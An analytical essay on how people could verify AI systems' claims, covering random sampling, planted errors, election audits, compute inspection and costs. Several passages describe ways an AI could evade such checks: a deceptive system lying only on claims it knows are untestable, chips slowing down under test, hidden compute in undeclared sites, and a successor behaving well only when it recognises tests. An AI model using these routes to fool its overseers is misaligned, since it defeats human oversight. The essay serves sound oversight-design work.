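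Mathematicians disagree about how much this gap matters. Heidari and Mohseni cite the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI in mathematics that bases its rules on the value of understanding. Terence Tao, one of the Fields medallists who signed the September statement, told an audience at Caltech that problem-solving is only a means to broader ends, and that mathematicians often learn more from failed attempts than from the final solution. Someone who only needs a fast algorithm may not care about the gap. Verification is enough for a base meant to check claims, if people can be sure of the statement being proved, but a million lines of correct code may be almost useless to a base meant to preserve understanding until somebody explains them.

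Five physicists could judge a million lines of Lean because they had spent their careers on the theory and knew how the theorem should be stated. A human-operable base would need a similar group for each field in which people want to check theorems, as well as people who can read Lean. If young mathematicians stop working on hard problems because AI solves them first, fewer people will know a field well enough to notice when a formally correct theorem is not the intended one.

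## Which claims to check when there are too many

The five physicists had one announced result to judge, but mathematicians who opened OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had to decide for themselves where to start. The staff of a human-operable base would have to make that choice every year. Suppose the AI system makes 10,000 claims a year that the health agency might act on, and the base can test 100 of them.

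### What random checks can find

The simplest rule is to draw the 100 claims at random. If a fraction f of all claims is false, one draw picks a true claim with probability 1 − f. As long as the staff draw only a small part of the total, the chance that n draws all pick true claims is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the claims are false, the probability that 100 checks catch at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The staff would need about 300 checks for a 95 percent chance. This is the rule of three from the tablet trial, with false claims in place of allergic reactions. If 100 checks find no false claims, the staff can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 3 percent of claims are false, so there could still be almost 300 false claims.

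If just one of the 10,000 claims is false, 100 random checks have a 1 percent chance of finding it, and a 95 percent chance would take 9,500 checks. Random checks can therefore put an upper limit on a claimant's general error rate, but they are a poor way to catch one well-chosen falsehood.

### Checkers who miss errors

The formula assumes that checkers recognise every false claim they test. If they recognise only a share s of them, which is their sensitivity, each draw exposes a false claim with probability f × s, and the chance of catching at least one falls to

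1 − (1 − fs)ⁿ

Nuclear inspectors, who sample stored material to check whether any is missing, also separate the probability of selecting an item from the probability of identifying a problem with it, according to *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*.

| False claims among 10,000 | Share the checkers recognise | Chance of catching at least one in 100 checks | Checks for a 95 percent chance |
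|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | all | 63% | about 300 |
| 100 | 80% | 55% | about 370 |
| 100 | 30% | 26% | about 1,000 |
| 1 | all | 1% | 9,500 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.8% | impossible |

A sensitivity of 30 percent is realistic for people who only read a paper. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers at the medical journal BMJ three test papers, each with nine major errors added deliberately. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They were best at spotting biased randomisation. Short training courses made little difference. A later review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. Repeating an experiment should reveal more than reading about it, though the earlier replication projects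 suggest that even a well-run repeat misses some false claims.

Checkers also raise false alarms. In 2026, Wyoming's counties hand-counted a sample of ballots and compared the results with the machines' totals. Auditors in Campbell County found ten discrepancies, all of them mistakes by the people counting, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026). The base's staff should repeat a failed check before anyone accuses the claimant.

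Repeating every check would be wasteful, however. Two toxicologists who each recognise 80 percent of false claims, and whose misses are unrelated, would together recognise 96 percent. But if they both checked the same claims, they could test only 50 instead of 100. With 1 percent of claims false, their chance of catching at least one would drop from 55 to 38 percent. A second check makes more sense when a lot depends on a single claim.

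### Planting known errors

The staff can measure their sensitivity by planting errors. A colleague alters some claims the staff have already confirmed, for example by raising a safe concentration tenfold, and mixes them in with the real ones. The share of altered claims that the checkers reject estimates s. If they reject 40 out of 50, the estimate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 67 to 89 percent. Each planted claim uses one of the year's 100 checks, so at ten a year, reaching 50 would take five years. The colleague should keep the scores from the claimant, because they show which errors people miss.

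Checkers may catch a smaller share of false claims as the AI improves, because people tend to overlook things they seldom encounter. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searching for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half the cases contained one and 30 percent when one case in 100 did. They seem to miss more mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting a target. Radiologists and airport screeners show a similar pattern, according to studies cited in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). These were quick visual searches, and a toxicologist who spends weeks on one claim has more time to think. But if she has confirmed 200 claims in a row, she may well blame her own technique for the first result that contradicts the AI.

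Planted errors might counteract this. Airport screening systems already project images of guns and explosives into the X-ray pictures of real bags, and screeners whose monthly scores are too low have to retrain. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T that appeared in only one display in ten. The students found more of the Ts when the researchers added displays that contained a T and pointed it out afterwards. When the students had to look for two letters, the benefit depended on how often the researchers planted each one. Planted errors, like drills, might therefore do little to prepare the base's staff for errors of a new kind. The gain may also be modest in practice. In the breast-screening study *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve detection over having two people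 read each image.

### What election audits can teach

Election officials also have far more ballots than they can routinely check by hand, and many now use risk-limiting audits. They draw paper ballots at random, compare them with the machine's results, and continue until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that an audit will stop short of a full count when the reported outcome is wrong.

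In the most efficient version, officials compare each ballot they draw with the machine's reading of that ballot. With a risk limit of 10 percent and no discrepancies, they may stop after 4.8/m ballots, where m is the winner's margin divided by the number of ballots cast. If 10,000 people voted and the winner beat the runner-up by 4,000 to 3,500, m is 5 percent and 96 ballots are enough.

This follows from the detection formula. If the reported winner really lost or tied, the machines must have given the winner at least 250 of the runner-up's votes, or 2.5 percent of all ballots. The chance that 96 random draws miss all of those is 0.975⁹⁶, or about 9 percent. A wrong outcome needs many wrong ballots, so f cannot be tiny. In the Texas Senate race of November 2026, the reported margin was nearly 1.2 million out of about 10 million ballots, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary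 of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). By the same rule, about 40 ballots could have been enough.

Individual ballots may still be wrong. An audit in Georgia that month found discrepancies in 204 of 4.2 million ballots, none of which would have changed a result, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). A health agency cannot accept individual errors as easily, because one false claim about drinking water can do great harm even if the other 9,999 are true.

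Election audits are a better model for checking the many readings behind a single claim. Suppose the claim that the solvent is harmless depends on 10,000 culture plates, and the conclusion would change only if at least 5 percent of them had been misread. If that many were misread, people recounting 59 plates drawn at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one misreading. But Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit may be "mere theater" without good evidence that the ballots are intact. Recounting the plates would be equally pointless if the claimant had prepared them.

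Audits of this kind also need a draw that nobody can predict. Before Pennsylvania's audit of its November 2026 election, ten state employees took turns rolling ten-sided dice to produce a 20-digit number that determined which batches of ballots counties had to recount (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*, 2026). The base's staff could close the list of the year's claims before rolling the dice, so that the claimant would not know which claims to be careful about.

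People checking AI claims would find it harder to copy what election officials do when the evidence is weak. According to *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009), an audit with a fixed sample is not risk-limiting, because a risk-limiting audit must be able to grow into a full count. People who can test 100 claims a year cannot grow their sample to 10,000. If they found a false claim, the agency would need another fallback, such as suspending decisions based on the same method until people have tested more of its results.

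The list of claims also has to be complete. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) studies audits in which officials pick a random paper ballot, read the number printed on it and look up the machine's record for that number. If several ballots carry the same number, the machine may also hold records that match no paper ballot. Officials can never draw those records, so an adversary could use them to change the reported result. The paper therefore adds a test for duplicate numbers. The base has a similar gap when an engineer acts on something the AI system told her in conversation and nobody enters it in the list. The staff could look for such gaps by picking recent decisions at random, such as a new limit for the solvent, and checking whether the AI claims behind each one are on the list.

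### Choosing by stakes, by dependence or after a delay

Heidari and Mohseni propose a rule for choosing which findings to explain first among those that people have verified but do not yet understand. Priority should go to findings whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse, that many others depend on, or that bear on people's ability to direct research. Since Heidari and Mohseni count replication by an AI as verification, the base would have to apply the rule earlier, when deciding what to test.

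Choosing claims by their stakes can prevent much more damage than choosing at random. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 claims would each do 100 times as much damage if false as each of the rest, and all claims are equally likely to be false. Testing those 100 would prevent about 50 times as much expected damage as testing 100 at random. But the agency has to estimate the stakes itself, since a claimant that supplied the estimates could describe its riskiest claim as a minor one. A claimant that knew the rule could also put a false claim just below the cut-off, so it would be safer to give every claim some chance of being tested. The staff might, for example, test 60 of the 100 most important claims and 40 of the rest, choosing at random within each group. Each important claim would then have a 60 percent chance of being tested, and each of the others about 0.4 percent.

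Ranking claims by how many other results depend on them leads to somewhat different choices. If the AI system used one measurement of how liver cells take up solvents in 2,000 later studies, an error in it could make all of them wrong. A widely used result gets some testing when independent laboratories do the later work, because they may notice that something is wrong. That protection largely disappears if the same AI system does the later studies. Applying this rule requires a record of which results rely on which. Heidari and Mohseni propose that authors disclose when an argument relies on a finding nobody understands, which would supply part of that record. On its own, the rule could miss the solvent limit, because perhaps no other study depends on it, even though thousands of people drink the water.

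The staff can also archive claims and test them years later. By then they may know which claims people acted on and which forecasts came true, and they may have better methods. But waiting does not raise the share of claims they can test. If 10,000 new claims arrive every year and the staff test 100, they test 1 percent in the long run, whether they draw from this year's claims or from the archive. A dangerous claim may also have caused harm by the time they test it.

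An archive is useful only if nobody can alter it. In June 2026, when Georgia began auditing two primary runoffs, an official posted a hash of the machine tallies online, according to The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026). A hash is a short code computed from a file, and practically any change to the file changes the code, so anyone could later confirm that the tallies had not changed. The base's staff could publish a hash of each claim and its data on the day the claim arrives. They would also have to ask for everything they need then, because most of the research systems Ding and colleagues examined do not release their seeds or logs.

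### When the threat of a check deters false claims

A check may prevent false claims as well as find them, if the claimant expects to be caught and has something to lose. Let q be the chance that the staff test a particular false claim and recognise it as false, L what the claimant loses if that happens, and G what it gains from the false claim. A false claim does not pay if the expected loss is greater than the gain:

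qL > G

With 100 random checks and a sensitivity of 80 percent, q is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.8 percent, so the loss has to be more than 125 times the gain.

The mixed selection rule lets a smaller penalty deter lying. Suppose a false claim gains the claimant 100 units if it is one of the 100 important ones and 1 unit otherwise. With purely random checks, the penalty would have to exceed 12,500 units to deter a lie about an important claim. With 60 checks on the important claims and 40 on the others, a penalty of about 210 units would deter a lie about an important claim, and about 310 would deter a lie about any claim. But if the penalty can be imposed only once, as when the agency stops using the system, a claimant that has already told one lie risks little more by telling others.

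Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, simulated deterrence among human scientists. In their model of 100 laboratories, those that publish more are more likely to have successors that copy their habits. Without audits, careless work took over in nearly every run, but auditing 1.94 percent of papers prevented this in 95 percent of runs. Most of the benefit came from an assumption that audited laboratories, and those connected to them, work harder afterwards. The simulation shows that a few audits could be enough if people respond that way, but it is not evidence that they do, let alone that an AI system would.

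The condition applies fairly directly to the company that runs an AI system, which can lose contracts or face lawsuits. It is less clear what the system itself would lose. It might not be trying to avoid withdrawal or retraining, and retraining it on the lies people catch might teach it to tell only the ones they miss. No penalty would deter a claimant that expected one lie to put it beyond anyone's control. The agency must also be able to carry out its threat, which it cannot do if the city's water plant would stop without the system. Deterrence also does nothing to prevent honest mistakes.

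### From the claims people can check to the rest

People cannot test some claims in time, or at all. They can use an AI system's record on the tested claims to draw statistical conclusions about the rest only if the tested claims were a random sample of all the claims. If the staff could draw only from the claims they know how to test, even a perfect record does not limit how many of the others could be wrong.

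Suppose the staff know how to test 7,000 of the 10,000 claims. Those 7,000 are all true, but 300 of the other 3,000 are false, which is 3 percent of the total. Checking 100 claims drawn at random from the whole list would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false claim. If the staff draw only from the 7,000, they will find none, however many they test.

It can still be reasonable to infer from claims that can be checked to claims that can't, if the same process produces both, they are similarly difficult, and the claimant can't tell which ones can be checked. For example, the agency may be able to test the toxicity of 50 chemicals from a closely related family of 200 because it happens to have samples of those 50. If the AI system was right about all 50 and did not know which ones the agency had, that is good evidence that it is reliable on the other 150.

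Even an honest claimant may not meet these conditions. The claims people cannot test are often about slow, rare or distant effects, which are also harder for an AI system to get right. During training, developers can correct the system mostly on questions whose answers somebody knows, so it has probably had less correction on other questions.

The inference also fails if the claimant can tell which claims are checkable. A deceptive system would then be accurate about those claims and lie only about the rest, so its record would be as clean as an honest system's. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the AI system is deceptive. If a deceptive system lied in 1 percent of its claims without knowing which ones the staff could test, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 reliable checks. After 300 clean results, the agency could lower its estimate to about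 half a percent. If the system does know which claims the staff can test, the estimate should stay at 10 percent even after 3,000 clean results.

The staff can make it harder to tell which claims they can test. They can publish how they draw claims without publishing which methods they have, although outsiders would then find it harder to judge their work. They can also archive the claims they cannot test now, so that the claimant has to consider methods that nobody has invented yet. Occasionally, they can put a great deal of effort into testing a randomly chosen claim that looks untestable. If each such test took as much work as 20 ordinary checks, five would use up the whole year. But if the tests were reliable, those five would have a 41 percent chance of finding at least one of the 300 false claims among the 3,000, while 100 ordinary checks would have no chance.

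## Whether the base could check the claims that matter most

The base may be unable to check some of the claims that people most need to check. Suppose people make an agreement with a group of AI systems that develop medicines and run power grids. In return, the systems accept a limit on the computing they use and promise that their successors will keep to the terms. People would then have to decide whether to believe that a new vaccine is safe, that a data centre is within its limit, and that a successor will honour the agreement.

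### A new vaccine

The base could test a vaccine much as it would test the liver tablet. It could give the vaccine to 15,000 volunteers and a dummy injection to 15,000 others, then follow them all for six months. If none of the vaccinated people had a particular severe reaction, the rule of three would put the risk of that reaction below about 1 in 5,000.

Rarer harms appear only once many more people have had the vaccine. In 1998 US regulators licensed RotaShield, an infant vaccine against a virus that causes diarrhoea. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed a dangerous folding of the bowel, against one of about 4,600 on placebo, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Within a year of the launch, doctors had reported 15 cases, and health officials suspended the vaccine. They did not need to know how it caused the folding to do so. Later studies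 put the risk at about 1 in 10,000.

The agency could prepare for this by releasing its vaccine in stages. Suppose the vaccine gives 1 person in 10,000 a nerve disorder that 1 in 50,000 would have developed in the same months anyway. Hospitals would see about 120 cases among the first million people instead of 20, and a clerk could notice the difference from a tally on paper. The agency might have its answer within a year.

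A good trial does not guarantee that later batches are safe. In 1955, a year after a large trial of the polio vaccine, some batches from Cutter Laboratories contained live virus. They left well over a hundred people paralysed and killed ten. The base would have to keep testing vials it picked at random from the factory.

The base could not rule out late harm from a vaccine. Nearly all known side effects of vaccines have appeared within about two months of the injection, so a year of monitoring is good protection against an honest mistake. It is much weaker protection against a claimant that designed a vaccine to cause harm after five years, because no trial can make that harm appear sooner.

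### A data centre's computing

People can check a data centre faster, because computing takes electricity. Inspectors could clamp their own meters to the cables that enter the building. Suppose the meters read 100 megawatts. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, draws about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling, and does at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The site could therefore power about 71,000 of these chips, and in a month they could do at most

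71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations

For comparison, the European Union's AI law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

A hidden generator on the site would bypass the electricity meters, but chips turn practically all the electricity they use into heat. Carrying away 100 megawatts takes about 2.4 tonnes of cooling water per second if the water warms by 10 °C. With simple instruments, inspectors can measure the water's flow and its temperature on the way in and out, then check whether the heat matches the metered electricity. But if they can measure the heat only to within 5 percent, they could miss 5 megawatts, enough for about 3,600 chips to do 10²⁵ operations in about a month.

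The inspectors also need to know how much computing the chips do per unit of energy. If an AI system had designed chips three times as efficient as the H100, the site could do three times as much computing with the same electricity, and the meters would show no change. Inspectors could take random chips from the racks, time them on a large matrix multiplication and check the answer with Freivalds' test. However, a chip that slowed down during the test would seem less capable than it is, much as Volkswagen's cars seemed cleaner than they were because they cut their emissions during tests.

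A first inspection might take a few days, and the meters would then give daily readings. These would cover only the sites that people know about, and an operator could spread the same amount of computing over a hundred undeclared warehouses. People also couldn't tell from the readings what the computing was for. Large training runs make thousands of chips work and pause together, so the power draw swings, but an operator can smooth the swings by giving the chips filler work. Better algorithms also get more out of each operation, so a system could stay within the computing limit and still become far more capable than people expected when they set it.

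### A successor's promise

People cannot test the claim about the successor until the successor exists. They can then give it chances to break the agreement and see whether it takes them, but it might behave well only because it recognises the tests. The present system's good record is weak evidence too, because the successor will have had different training. The claim may also be made honestly but still be wrong, because developers cannot reliably predict the results of training, and the present system may be no better at predicting them.

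People could use the base to check the conditions that would limit the damage if the successor broke the promise. Inspectors could confirm that the successor runs only in certain buildings, and engineers could cut the power to one of them to make sure the switch works. A city could run its water plant by hand for a day every year to check that it still can. Most of these checks would take only days, but they would not show what the successor intends. A treaty carries a similar uncertainty because later governments will have to keep it. Other countries have often had time to respond to a broken treaty, but people might not have that time with an AI system.

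### Outcomes without mechanisms

The main argument for the base is that people can often tell whether an AI is serving them well without understanding its reasoning. They care largely about outcomes such as health, food, air and power supply, which they can measure without knowing how they came about.

During London's cholera epidemic of 1854, the physician John Snow counted deaths in houses supplied by two water companies. There were 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by the company that drew its water from the polluted stretch of the Thames, and 37 per 10,000 supplied by the one that drew it further upstream. Anyone could compare these numbers, even though most doctors rejected Snow's theory that people caught cholera from water and Robert Koch didn't show which bacterium causes the disease until about thirty years later.

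Medicine still depends heavily on such comparisons. People have taken the diabetes drug metformin for over 70 years, and scientists still do not fully know how it works, according to Carter. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete explanation of how it worked, according to Heidari and Mohseni.

Some outcomes are easy to measure. To measure fine particles in air, a technician can pump 24 cubic metres through a filter in a day and weigh the filter before and after. At 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre, the filter gains 240 micrograms, which a sensitive balance can detect.

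Measuring outcomes also helps when there are too many claims to check. An AI system might go from making 10,000 claims a year to making ten million, but the list of things people want to protect grows much more slowly. If the base tracks deaths, harvests, air and water quality, and power cuts, it has a chance of noticing serious harm from a false claim that nobody tested.

However, the base's staff could not tell from the figures which claim was false. If deaths rose by 2 percent in a year when AI systems had changed a thousand things, the staff would have to work out which change was responsible. This would be easier if the changes had started in some districts before others, in an order that people drew at random.

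Evans and Duede argue in *After science* that people's ability to control nature is beginning to outpace their understanding of it, and that this could weaken the curiosity that drives scientists to look for new questions and methods. Weaker curiosity would also be a problem for outcome checks, because somebody has to wonder whether a liver tablet affects fertility before anyone measures it.

### Harm that comes late or goes unmeasured

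Waiting to measure an outcome can delay action by years, as the history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, shows. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out from the chemical reactions that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had clearly measured a loss. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent. If people had waited for that measurement, they would have started to act years later. The damage lasts for decades, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover around 2066.

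The episode also supports keeping simple instruments. The British scientists used a hand-operated device whose design dated from the 1920s. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as suspect and scientists were still checking them.

An AI system judged by a measurement may also find ways to improve the measurement without improving the outcome. In 2016, officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an lowered their pollution readings by stuffing cotton gauze into the monitors. The base could move its air pumps without notice, but that protects only the outcomes someone has thought to measure.

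Loss of human influence might never appear in such measurements. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they need human labour and thought. If AI replaces both, these institutions will have less reason to serve people, and the effects will reinforce one another. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little incentive to represent its citizens. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, and strong economic growth could hide it. In the early stages, the base's measurements might show good health, plentiful food and clean air every year while people gradually lost any say over how long those conditions lasted.

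*Gradual Disempowerment* argues for mechanisms by which people could lose influence, but does not measure how much they have lost. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. But the base's staff do not need to accept the whole scenario to see that their list of outcomes leaves out human influence. They could add measures of it, such as how often officials reject an AI's recommendation and whether the rejection holds, but these are much harder to interpret than a death count.

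### When checks are slower than the AI

A clinical trial takes months, but an AI system can act on a finding within hours. If it changes a city's medical guidance every week and each change takes a year to test, 52 changes will be in force before the first result arrives. Their effects will have mixed, so the staff may have no unaffected group left for comparison.

People could require the system to wait, as regulators do with new drugs, and for a vaccine this may be reasonable. Waiting would be harder for the many decisions where speed is the benefit. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely, and firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to firms that don't. Heidari and Mohseni would let researchers skip the work of understanding in emergencies, if the stakes were exceptional and the public had agreed democratically.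 A claimant that wanted to avoid a check would then have a reason to call its project urgent.

Zenil, Tegner and colleagues (2026) propose "graded autonomy", in which AI systems do science at machine speed but stay tied to human priorities, verifiable mechanisms and forms of understanding that suit the field. For the base, the most useful way to grade decisions may be by how easily people can undo them. An AI system that balances a power grid can act without prior checks if engineers can return to the old controller, since a failure would be obvious within minutes. An AI system that proposes releasing an engineered microbe should wait for the slow test even if the rest of the proposal looks good.

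The share of claims that people can check may also shrink. If the staff could test 70 percent of claims now, and the number of claims doubled every year while the number they could test stayed the same, they could test less than 9 percent after three years. The number they could test might even fall. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and individuals stop investing in human skills as soon as they expect AI to take over the work.

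People already trust chess programs whose moves they often cannot explain. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers. But Carter writes that a human partner added nothing after AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess in 2017 by playing against itself. People can still judge the outcome of a game, because even a beginner can see which side is in checkmate. Few scientific claims are settled so clearly and so early.

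### Learning from AlphaZero and AlphaGo

People might keep up better if they could learn from the systems that have surpassed them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach grandmasters chess ideas from AlphaZero that had not come up in human games.

To find an idea, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with lines it had considered and rejected, then looked for a pattern in the network's internal signals that was consistently stronger in the chosen line. They kept a pattern only if an earlier version of AlphaZero did not have it but could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They dropped 27.1 percent of the rest because human games accounted for those patterns at least as well as AlphaZero's games did.

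Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles that called for these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles of the same kinds.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters solved 25 percent of the first set of puzzles before the lesson and 47 percent of the second set after it. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and did worse on two. One idea involved giving up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a long-term advantage. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Nobody tried the second set without the lesson, so those puzzles may have been easier, or the lesson may have just encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves.

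The evidence from the board game Go covers far more people. In 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, estimated how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own best move. By this measure, the quality of play had hardly changed in 66 years, but after programs like AlphaGo appeared it rose by about 0.6 percentage points for ordinary moves and about 1.1 points for novel moves, meaning the first move in each game to depart from every recorded sequence.

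The players did more than memorise the program's moves. Moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved, and so did moves after the twentieth, by which time 99 percent of games had reached a sequence nobody had recorded. *Computers and chess masters* describes a related study in which Korean players without access to the software during their army service did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did, which makes it more likely that the software caused the improvement. The paper also describes another study in which the gains levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. So people can learn from a superhuman system, but they may not keep pace with it.

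### Whether an expert taught by an AI can still check it

Both studies used an AI system as the standard. A grandmaster's answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, and a Go move counted as good if KataGo rated it highly. This is fairly safe in games because the programs have shown their skill by winning. It would be a serious problem for the toxicologist. If the claimant taught her to interpret cell cultures and then marked her answers, her score could rise simply because she had learned to agree with it.

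Go players seem to play more like the AI programs they learn from. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, human players' moves have matched those of the programs much more often since 2017. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had disrupted opening moves only modestly and briefly. Beheim takes this as a sign that people and programs were converging. The diversity of openings has also declined recently, but AI may not be the cause, because the network of players has changed from many small groups to a few large ones.

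Experts who share the AI's habits may also share its blind spots. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, the program that served as judge in the study by Shin and colleagues, with a tactic that no strong human player would have fallen for. ZME Science's *AI humiliated the world's Go champions now humans are making a comeback* reports that the tactic also worked against Leela Zero, another top program. Another computer program had found the weakness, but Pelrine, a far weaker player than KataGo, could exploit it without help. A student who had learned to judge positions only from KataGo might have misjudged the positions this tactic creates too.

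The toxicologist can learn a method from anyone if she can test it without the teacher. If the claimant shows her a faster way to detect liver poisons, she can test it on known poisons under coded labels. She should still use an older method on some samples, because the claimant could have taught her a method that detects every known poison but misses the solvent.

The toxicologist's judgment about which questions to ask is harder to check, because no set of known samples can test it. An article published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences offers a partial answer. It describes Theseus, an algorithm built so that people could use the solutions a computer designs. Its developers drew on the philosopher Henk de Regt's idea that someone who understands a principle can apply it to new situations without doing the full calculation. By that standard, the toxicologist has learned something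 real if she correctly predicts the result of an experiment that the claimant never discussed. The base could also keep some staff whom no AI has taught and investigate cases where they disagree with the AI-taught staff.

### Rival AI systems as checkers

Other people would have AI systems from competing developers check one another. A rival system could examine a vaccine's design in hours and would keep up as AI advanced. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which considers this approach for software, calls combining models from different vendors the most direct technical answer to models failing together. It finds that this works only in part, with less than half the improvement expected if the models' errors were independent.

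The usual objection is that the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

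*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of models that judge other models' answers, puts the correlation between the errors of leading models from different providers at 0.42. If each of two models is wrong with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If p is 5 percent, both would be wrong on one question in 400 with no correlation, and on about nine in 400 with a correlation of 0.42.

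This is a reason to keep human checkers even if they are much worse than the AI. Suppose a toxicologist gets 30 percent of the same questions wrong, but for reasons unrelated to the AI's. She and the AI would then both be wrong on only 1.5 percent, a smaller share than with the rival system as the checker. She would be the better checker as long as her error rate was below about 45 percent. However, if an AI had taught her, her errors might no longer be unrelated to the AI's.

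Adding more models may help less than their pairwise correlations suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on 3.3 percent of one set of questions, about 30 times the share that a standard statistical model predicted from those correlations. Limiting the group to one model per provider did not close the gap. A majority vote can also miss the right answer when some model has it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

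The same two AI systems can look independent in one study and not in another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Google's Gemini. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts, found a correlation of 0.74 between versions of the same two models, while human forecasters usually have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. People who rely on rival systems would therefore have to measure the correlation again for every kind of claim and every new version, using questions whose answers somebody had established independently.

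These correlations are between honest mistakes. Rival systems might also both benefit from hiding something, for instance if each stood to gain from more computing power than the agreement allows, and no test on ordinary questions would reveal that.

Rival AI systems are most useful when they point people to something they can check. If a rival reports that a vaccine may damage the kidneys, it can name a blood test that would show the damage, and technicians can run it. If it identifies a warehouse that gives off too much heat, an inspector can visit. People lose some time if the rival is wrong, and they learn little if it reports nothing. But if it predicts that the successor will break the agreement, it can at best name a test of how the successor behaves today, so people would have to decide how much to believe two AI systems that disagree about the future.

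## What the base costs and whether the money is better spent

Human checkers can be useful even if they are much less accurate than an AI system, as long as they make different mistakes. But somebody has to pay them every year, and in most years they may find nothing wrong.

### An illustrative budget

Nobody appears to have published a budget for a human-operable base. The illustrative budget here combines invented round numbers with a few published costs.

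Suppose the United States kept experts in 200 specialties, such as toxicology or the measurement of mass, and each expert cost $300,000 a year, including salary, benefits, bench space and support staff. Fifty experts in each specialty would cost 200 × 50 × $300,000, or $3 billion a year. Having 600 in each, close to what Henrich's model requires for a fairly hard skill, would cost $36 billion a year.

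Suppose also that each expert needs $200,000 worth of instruments. A specialty with 50 experts would have $10 million of equipment, enough for one top-end electron microscope (about $7 million) or a few MRI scanners ($1 million to $3 million each). Replacing the instruments every ten years and spending a tenth of their price on maintenance each year would cost $40,000 per expert per year.

The checks also cost money. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology spent about $2 million and completed 50 experiments, or about $40,000 each. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the main trials behind newly approved US drugs cost a median of about $41,000 per patient. At that price, the liver-tablet trial with 582 workers would cost about $24 million. The budget allows for 2,000 laboratory replications and 20 trials a year.

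| Yearly cost | 50 experts per specialty | 600 experts per specialty |
|---|---|---|
| People | $3.0 billion | $36.0 billion |
| Instruments | $0.4 billion | $4.8 billion |
| 2,000 laboratory replications | $0.08 billion | $0.08 billion |
| 20 trials | $0.48 billion | $0.48 billion |
| Total | $4.0 billion | $41.4 billion |

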